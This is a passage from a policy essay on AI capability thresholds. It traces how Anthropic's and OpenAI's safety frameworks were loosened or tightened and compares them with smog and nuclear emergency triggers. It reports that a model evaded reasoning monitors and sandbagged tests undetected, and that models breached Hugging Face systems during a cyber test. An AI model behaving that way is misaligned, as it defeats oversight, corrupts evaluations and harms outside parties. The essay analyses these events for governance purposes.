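| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; more outside advice | Longer testing interval; no sixfold margin; one trigger became a checkpoint |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | None | ASL-3 security excludes more insiders |
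| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; public roadmap; outside review in some cases | No general duty to pause |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Second way to cross the research threshold | Harder reading of the first way |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Less deadly biological weapons count | The model must replace a specialist |
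| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Higher research threshold; fewer staff must see the full Risk Report |

In the table, most of the stricter changes concern what Anthropic must report and who may look at it, while most of the looser ones concern when Anthropic must act or how much protection it must have in place.

By the tests for telling learning from erosion, version 2.0 is mixed. I would count much of it as learning, because Anthropic had used the testing rules for a year and found real problems with them. Version 2.2 looks more like erosion, since it only loosened the policy, came just before the requirement would apply, and didn't rest on new evidence.

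Version 3.0 explains its changes better but does worse at replacing what it removed. Anthropic exchanged a duty to stop for a conditional duty, an option and a promise to report. Its reasons were only partly new. It had known from the start that the later safeguards might be too much for one company, but it had since learned that governments were not going to help and that its tests would stay ambiguous. The people who decided on the change were also those the old rule burdened, since the chief executive and the policy's responsible officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

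Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It could have kept the pause in its policy and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it would never have to pause, which outsiders would have found much harder to spot. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent.

The timing is also evidence against the idea that pressure on a rule peaks after its first burdensome use. Anthropic says ASL-3 was manageable, and its public account mentions no pause under the old rule. It dropped the duty to pause before reaching the more demanding levels. Kydland and Prescott's time-inconsistency problem fits better, because a promise to stop was easy to make and useful in 2023 but looked much less attractive as the time to keep it approached.

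### Slowing down by choice in November 2026

Nine months after giving up the general duty to pause, Anthropic slowed down voluntarily. In September, Amodei had called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing. He still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

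Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

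The last step was a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. The wait comes closest to a rule because it has a fixed length and a clear starting point. But Amodei called it an experiment, and Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

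These steps go beyond what Appendix A clearly required. They also weaken the argument Anthropic made in February, because they show that a company in a close race could slow down alone for six weeks. They are little evidence of whether it could do so for a year. Investors didn't seem alarmed, either. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on the news.

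When it delayed training, Anthropic required "a higher standard" of alignment and security than it had, which is roughly what the 2023 policy would have done. But the delay is a flawed substitute for that policy because Anthropic chose the standard privately. Outsiders won't know in January whether it has met the standard or just decided to stop waiting. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and they may be able to answer that question.

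Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the training delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the project's model slightly underestimates this. The figure is much smaller than six weeks because research continues while the training run waits. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

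Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes for the law would delay it by about four months, well short of the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. The delays would be short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

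All these figures come from one forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. They also measure only part of the training delay's purpose, which included allowing six weeks of security work before the model existed and could be stolen. Lifland welcomed the steps as going in the right direction but not far enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and now wrote that Amodei was offering to slow to 85.

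The harshest criticism came before the essay. On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed the statement. The signatories also include Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of speeding it up, so they are unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

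"Weakened" is accurate, at least for the duty to pause, but "quietly" is less fair. Anthropic explained the February rewrite at length and logged the smaller changes, although few people are likely to read a changelog entry about insiders in a security standard. Amodei's essay followed 12 days later, but the training delay had started in November, and the public record doesn't show whether the criticism influenced it.

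## How OpenAI, Google and lawmakers have treated capability thresholds

Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause before any model had triggered it. OpenAI kept an instruction to "halt further development" in its safety framework. In August 2026, OpenAI found that a new model, Astra, might have reached the level at which that instruction applies, and it released the model four weeks later.

### From four levels to two

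OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI was to score each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower.

The document includes a worked example close to what happened in 2026. In it, forecasts show that a model will reach critical cyber ability within six months, when its training ends. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can bring the risk back down to high. An outside auditor checks this if OpenAI can find a qualified one.

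OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version in April 2025. It was the first revision since the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new framework keeps two levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

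| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk with safeguards must be medium or lower | High and Critical models need safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm |
| During development | Risk with safeguards must be high or lower | High models need strong security; Critical models also need safeguards, and OpenAI must halt until it has specified them |
| Critical cyber ability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software, unaided | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
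| Critical research ability | Does AI research with full autonomy | Is a superhuman researcher, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |

The revision made the Critical cyber threshold easier to reach, since no model could plausibly break *all* software. A model can still reach it the second way, by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI made the research threshold harder to reach and removed persuasion from the framework. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that its purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks".

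The release rule may have been loosened the most. It used to require a score of medium, which was a fixed requirement even though OpenAI did the scoring. The new wording, "sufficiently minimize", has no number attached. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company, but said the text "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets no level of assurance for safeguards.

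### The clause about rivals

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, publicly announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the other developer. The 2023 version had no such clause.

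If protection were scored out of ten, with OpenAI at eight and a careless rival at three, OpenAI could drop to just above three if it thought this added little to the danger. That condition becomes easier to meet as the rival creates more danger, because there is less left for anyone else to add. Two companies with the same clause couldn't drag each other down, since each would have to stay above the other, but one careless company could still lower the minimum for everybody.

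The clause covers safeguards that OpenAI already requires. OpenAI must announce any use of the clause, so its use is fairly easy to monitor. OpenAI's published reasons for releasing Astra don't rely on it.

### A breach below the Critical level

OpenAI's models' scores on one hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026.

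In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test when they compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model that the company has since deactivated.

Astra played no part in the breach, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. The breach is therefore evidence that the framework set the threshold for some protections too high. It required security controls for High models during development, but required the fuller safeguards against a model's own actions throughout development only for Critical models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been monitoring every training run and test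 in which models used tools.

### What OpenAI stopped for Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. The example in the 2023 framework had assumed six months' notice.

| Date, 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What it stopped or resumed |
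|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Critical still possible | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and many other workloads paused |
| 28 August | No new finding announced | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical confirmed, safeguards sufficient | Still held back some small experimental runs |
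| 3 September | Same | Released GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI also paused for two weeks some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its August post gives both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the pause as a response to the breach. If so, an accident rather than a threshold prompted one of the most disruptive steps.

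OpenAI's framework required a halt until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls, some of which it was still putting in place. A strict reader could say that OpenAI only partly complied. OpenAI could reply that "cannot rule out" is not the same as "has reached", and that its standard existed by the time it confirmed the rating 25 days later.

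The lenient reading is defensible, but it would make the clause easy to satisfy, because OpenAI could put off the finding while it built what the finding required. The NRC forbids nuclear operators to delay a declaration in this way. OpenAI did act publicly during those 25 days, unlike Delhi's CAQM during its 40-hour wait in November 2024. Even on the strict reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified an adequate standard, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the company would stop for a year if it couldn't devise one.

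The definition of Critical cyber ability in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the released model, matches the April 2025 text, so OpenAI had not raised the threshold. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. The people applying the rule to Astra therefore had to work out the Critical safeguards during the emergency, much as Japanese officials had to set a relocation level after the Fukushima accident had begun. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the same three risk categories and the High and Critical levels.

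### The safeguards at release

Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, isolated its test environments and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to stop the work if they can't. This rule is itself a small graded trigger, and it is well designed because the default in cases of doubt is to stop. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

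OpenAI relies on several layers of safeguards for outside users. Astra itself refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and further filters check the conversation. Four private testing firms found no bypass of the full set of safeguards that was severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find some new bypasses, which it says it has addressed.

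Vetted security professionals get a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested requests to demonstrate that a software flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% under the normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. But for this group, safety depends much more on whether OpenAI has vetted the right people and whether anyone steals their accounts.

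OpenAI also disclosed that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which counts against the safeguards because the monitors read that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and it judged the safeguards sufficient. But a threshold based on test scores depends on the model trying its best, and this result is evidence that a model could hide a lack of effort.

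### Was the rating right?

OpenAI's specialists supervised Astra as it worked on a widely used browser and an operating system, but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Two products are not obviously "many" critical systems, so the rating involved some judgement.

Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used the lack of a successful attack as an excuse to keep Astra at High. It gave the model the higher rating even though this brought delays and public attention.

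The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, later tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) says that security reviewers had checked the network's design and that nobody had planted a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

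Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, since 0.78¹² is roughly 5%. Even that rate would be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. However, AISI had switched the safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The test therefore supports OpenAI's rating of the models' capabilities, but it can't show whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

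The choice of tests matters in biology too, where OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical. OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level, partly because some versions of the model had found a clue to the answers in one of them. The change made no difference to the rating, though changing a test just as a stronger model arrives looks suspicious. Astra scored below the threshold on both retired tests (0% against a threshold of 30%, and 11% against 90%) and on all four tests in the new set.

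### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework's thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches that level. India's Supreme Court gave Delhi's smog plan a similar margin.

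In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged it still below the critical level. An alert calls for closer testing and preparation but doesn't block a release, so this was a much easier test of the rule than Astra's.

Google's main requirement for releasing a model that reaches a critical level is a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The September 2025 version of its policy extended this requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, which closes part of the gap that the Hugging Face breach later exposed at OpenAI.

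Google made a weaker commitment than OpenAI about how it will respond to rivals. The February 2025 version of its framework describes the protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and allows Google to decide whether to adopt them based on whether other developers adopt similar ones. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement and a higher level of protection than the rival's.

### What the law adds

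California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the clearest attempt to make these promises binding. It covers developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

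As amended, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows much the same model. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice is one way to show that they are doing so. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, follow it and keep it up to date. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

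For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% is €600 million. A delay of a few weeks could easily cost such a company more than $1 million, so California's penalty is unlikely to change the decision by itself. The lawsuit and the publicity may have more effect. In the earlier model of the hesitant official, a penalty adds to *m*, the blame for missing a real danger. Only the European penalty looks large enough to be comparable to the cost of acting.

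These laws also leave developers to decide which document is binding. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Its top cyber tier has the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but it includes no instruction to halt development. OpenAI must not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond what the law requires.

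A prosecutor might argue that the two documents should be read together, because OpenAI writes that they jointly describe its practices. Claiming to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it could also count as a misleading statement. But the promise to halt would probably be much easier to enforce if OpenAI had put it in the document it wrote for the regulators.

In California, a developer can lawfully drop a commitment by rewriting its framework, though this doesn't excuse earlier breaches. It must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could apparently loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later, which is the opposite of the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended. The published reasons do give critics something to examine. A rewrite helps a developer less in Europe, because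 the Act's duty to reduce serious risks applies whatever the developer's framework contains.

### Alleged breaches

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the requirement applied only to models that could also carry out long tasks without human direction, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

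The 2025 text partly supports both sides. Its list of duties for High cyber models includes safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, without conditions. The condition about long autonomous tasks appears beside the list, in the description of the risk. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model, as a possible response to growing autonomy. The plain wording favours the Midas Project, but OpenAI's reading isn't absurd. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by moving one phrase.

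In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety testing only weeks later. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. Until Google published the details, nobody outside the company could check whether the model had crossed a critical level, though the complaint didn't allege that it had.

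## What the smog and nuclear record can show about AI thresholds

AI developers have had capability thresholds only since 2023, and few models have reached one that required expensive measures. Cities and nuclear plants have decades of experience with similar rules, but that experience applies to AI only by analogy. A lesson from smog or reactors carries over if the conditions that produced it also exist in AI. CAQM waited in November 2024 because forecasters expected the air to improve, but AI companies have no similar reason to wait, since a model's abilities don't clear on their own. The Soviet medical officer who hesitated to evacuate Pripyat while the dose was below the official level is a more useful warning, since any company with a threshold can use a score just under it to justify not acting.

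### If-then commitments and the nuclear comparison

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of AI capability thresholds in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the general form, which is that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays if they aren't. He calls the capability a tripwire. In his example, a malicious person has a college education but no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

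Nobody can run that experiment, so developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on an easy test probably can't do the harder task, but doing well doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore suggested acting when tests show that the tripwire is near, which is also how Google's alert thresholds work.

He said he didn't expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought the idea would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, he later led the rewrite that dropped Anthropic's general duty to pause.

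*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that regulators of nuclear power, shipping, aviation and spaceflight often set limits on risk itself. A risk threshold caps the chance of a given harm, whereas a capability threshold concerns only what a model can do. Nuclear emergency plans have a similar pair of triggers, the projected dose and the condition of the plant. At Fukushima, officials had no usable dose forecasts, and the plant's condition turned out to be the better trigger. That is a point in favour of capability thresholds, but engineers had spent decades studying which failures lead to a radioactive release. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's score on a hacking exercise translates into damage.

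Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is software, hard to detect, mostly in private hands and changing fast. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where the fields differ, because learning that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself a lesson. Of the four groups of works in the review, only the one on domestic safety rules comes close to emergency triggers. The others concern the early atomic age, military strategy and international agreements. Hatz describes the domestic safety group as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks. The nuclear emergency classes give that optimism only limited support, because no American plant has had to declare the highest class since the NRC made the scheme compulsory. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025)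 still listed a review of other fields' emergency plans among its open research questions.

### Where AI is worse placed, and where better

| | Smog | Nuclear accidents | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Pollution readings and forecasts | Plant condition; radiation off site | Test scores and expert judgement |
| Who measures | Public agencies or their contractors | The operator on site; mostly authorities off site | The developer, with some outside testers |
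| Who declares | A public body | The operator, though officials order evacuations | The developer |
| Who pays for a false alarm | Builders, hauliers, drivers, families | Mostly residents who have to leave | The developer, its investors and customers |
| Do rivals gain from restraint? | Somewhat, if neighbouring cities keep factories open | Hardly | Yes |
| Does the danger pass by itself? | Usually within days | Iodine fades in weeks, caesium over decades | No |
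| Who can overrule | Courts and national ministries | Regulators, governors, ministers | Company leaders; regulators and courts in some cases |

People can tamper with a smog monitor, but smog can't react to being measured as an AI model can. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. The closest parallel in the smog record comes from the United States, where the air was slightly cleaner on the one day in six when monitors ran. That gap nearly vanished where monitors ran every third day. For AI, the equivalent of more frequent sampling is to watch models during ordinary work as well as in tests, which OpenAI began doing more widely after the Hugging Face breach.

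Competition is a bigger difference, and in the earlier model of the hesitant official it changes two of the numbers at once. With a cost of acting *C* = 10, averted harm *H* = 40 and blame *b* = 10, the official acts when the danger is more than 40% likely. Now suppose that half the harm would happen anyway, because a rival will release a similar model, and that losing customers to the rival doubles the cost of waiting. The cut-off becomes

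$$\frac{C+b}{H+b} = \frac{20+10}{20+10} = 1$$

so the company would gain nothing by holding back even if it were certain of the danger. The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on bad faith.

An AI pause also has no fixed end. Delhi's builders know that a closure will probably last days or weeks, but an AI company that stops until its safeguards are good enough may not know whether that will take a month or several years, so it can't set an upper limit on *C*.

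In other respects AI looks easier. Executives of six companies can meet in one room, whereas GRAP depends on more than 20 agencies and thousands of building sites. A developer usually has weeks to decide between training a model and releasing it, while a nuclear shift manager has 15 minutes, though the Hugging Face breach showed that a model can do harm before release. Other people can also repeat the tests, because the model stays available after the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra after its release, but nobody can remeasure Nanjing's air from 2013. Delaying a model may postpone real benefits, but it doesn't put bedridden patients on a bus for ten hours, as a nuclear evacuation can.

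### Outside measurement

China's transfer of nearly 1,500 air monitoring stations from cities to private firms is the best precedent for taking measurement away from those whom bad readings could hurt. The transfer may have helped, but cities then started buying other services from the firms that monitored them, and reported pollution showed a fall that satellite estimates didn't confirm. An AI evaluator that also sells advice to a developer, or depends on it for access to the next model, would have a similar conflict of interest.

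AI companies have accepted outside measurement in principle. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for an independent outside auditor, in addition to internal controls, an internal team to check them and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

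Proposals for binding rules go further. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, a requirement Anthropic says goes beyond California and New York law. Amodei also wants federal law to provide for evaluators who work inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's proposal for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure models or who would assess them. China's experience suggests that it matters a great deal who pays the assessor and what else the assessor is allowed to sell.

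### A duty to act or explain

Under this remedy, a company that reached a threshold would have to carry out the listed response unless it published its reasons not to. Mexico City's one-hour limit for declaring an alert and the NRC's 15-minute rule show that a default can work quickly. Three Mile Island shows why the default needs an exception, because Governor Thornburgh was right to check the NRC's mistaken evacuation advice before acting on it.

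Officials can nearly always find a reason to delay. In November 2024, CAQM's reason was a forecast of better air, which it gave to the Supreme Court after the delay. If CAQM had published that reason on the 13th, anyone could have compared it with the forecasting system's poor record on severe days. I think that makes the duty to publish reasons worthwhile, even if officials sometimes abuse it.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to announce any safeguard that it relaxes in response to a rival. Anthropic must give reasons in its Risk Reports, but it often has no duty to stop, so it has no breach to justify. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a broader rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, under which developers could pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same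 title, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

That criticism of the principle seems too harsh, since Hatz describes a similar burden of proof as a cornerstone of modern nuclear safety regulation. But a nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator, and "sufficient" will mean little if the company that wants to proceed also decides what counts as sufficient.

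### Treating a missing test as a bad result

The US Acid Rain Program fills gaps in a power plant's emissions record with high values, so operators don't gain by switching off a monitor. An AI rule could likewise treat a model as dangerous until its developer has tested it properly.

The 2024 Noto earthquake shows the risk of presuming danger whenever monitoring data are missing. Up to 18 radiation monitors stopped sending data, although no radiation had escaped. If officials had presumed danger around each of those monitors, they might have sent people onto roads blocked by landslides. A company that holds back a model for more testing loses money and perhaps its lead, but it doesn't strand anyone, so the presumption suits AI better than it suits evacuations.

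Anthropic acted on such a presumption in May 2025, and OpenAI partly did in August 2026. Each tightened its safeguards because it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI has since proposed a stricter version for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says structured safety documents should be required for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and it acknowledged how hard it would be to make the documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

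The presumption needs a limit. Karnofsky thinks tests will probably never fully rule out a tripwire capability, so a rule that demanded certainty would hold back every advanced model indefinitely. Models that can hide their abilities make this worse, because a low score then proves little. A more workable rule would apply the presumption only to tests that a developer skipped or ran half-heartedly, and would have someone outside the company judge ambiguous results.

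### Notice before a threshold changes

Nanjing raised its red-alert threshold from 300 to 450 within three months of first using it. A six-month notice period would have kept the old threshold in force for the rest of that winter and given residents time to ask why the new threshold was higher than any reading on record. The NRC's proposal to shrink emergency planning zones may be unwise, but the agency published it months before any final vote, which gives states and critics time to object.

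Fukushima is the strongest case against a fixed notice period. Three days after the tsunami, Japan raised the dose limit for emergency workers from 100 to 250 mSv. If the government had been required to give notice first, it would have had to break that requirement or withdraw workers from a plant that was melting down. An emergency exception could cover such cases if it expired automatically. Changes that make a rule stricter shouldn't need notice.

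California's SB 53 doesn't require a company to give notice before it changes its safety framework, only to explain the change afterwards. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, days before it applied. A month's notice would have kept the old wording in force when the standard took effect. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the 2026 rewrite, argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. That is a little too strong, since a company loses some trust when it breaks a public promise. A waiting period would further discourage changes without making the rule permanent.

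### Triggers that bind rivals together

If every company had to stop at the same threshold, holding back would again avert the whole harm of 40 at a cost of 10, and the cut-off would fall back from 100% to 40%. Beijing and its neighbours adopted a common smog standard for roughly this reason.

A joint rule also has to suit its more reluctant members. Beijing's red alert became harder to reach under the common standard, and Nanjing said it set its much higher threshold partly to match its province. A national ministry could also push those cities to act, but AI companies in different countries have no such authority above them.

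Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported on 12 September that a coordinated safety plan might be coming soon. The White House accord followed later that month, but the four layers that Mascellino describes are controls and audits, and none sets a level of ability at which all the signatories must stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting. Companies would need these before they could share a threshold, just as cities would find it hard to run a joint smog alert if each calculated the AQI in its own way.

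*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the same idea to states, which would agree to act once AI reached certain red lines. A reader asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. That objection is strong if the threshold sits at the brink, but weaker if the threshold leaves a margin. Lifland argues that restraint within the United States can't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

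A joint AI threshold that kept the current leader in first place could fail for the same reason as the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. One account in Hatz's review holds that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an interest in it. So far the United States and China have taken a much smaller step than a joint threshold, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

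### Cheap early tiers

Declaring an unusual event at an American nuclear plant has almost no drawbacks, and it gives staff practice and outside agencies an early warning.

Tiers that cause little disruption have two drawbacks. They may achieve little by themselves. Santiago's lowest alert tier, for example, had no clear effect on particle pollution. They also let a reluctant official respond without declaring a higher tier that the evidence supports. In November 2015 Beijing stayed at orange during four days of smog that arguably called for red. An AI company could likewise settle for "High" when the evidence points to "Critical", although OpenAI didn't do so with Astra.

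AI rules have gone further with this remedy than with the others, probably because it requires the least of companies. Google has its alert thresholds. The EU's code of practice has graded deadlines for reporting accidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives these as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. A report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, so a company risks less blame for a false alarm. Developers who sign the code must also estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier, so that authorities can prepare. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until it had tested the model for a few days, so an earlier estimate would have been useful to the authorities.

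### The case against fixed thresholds

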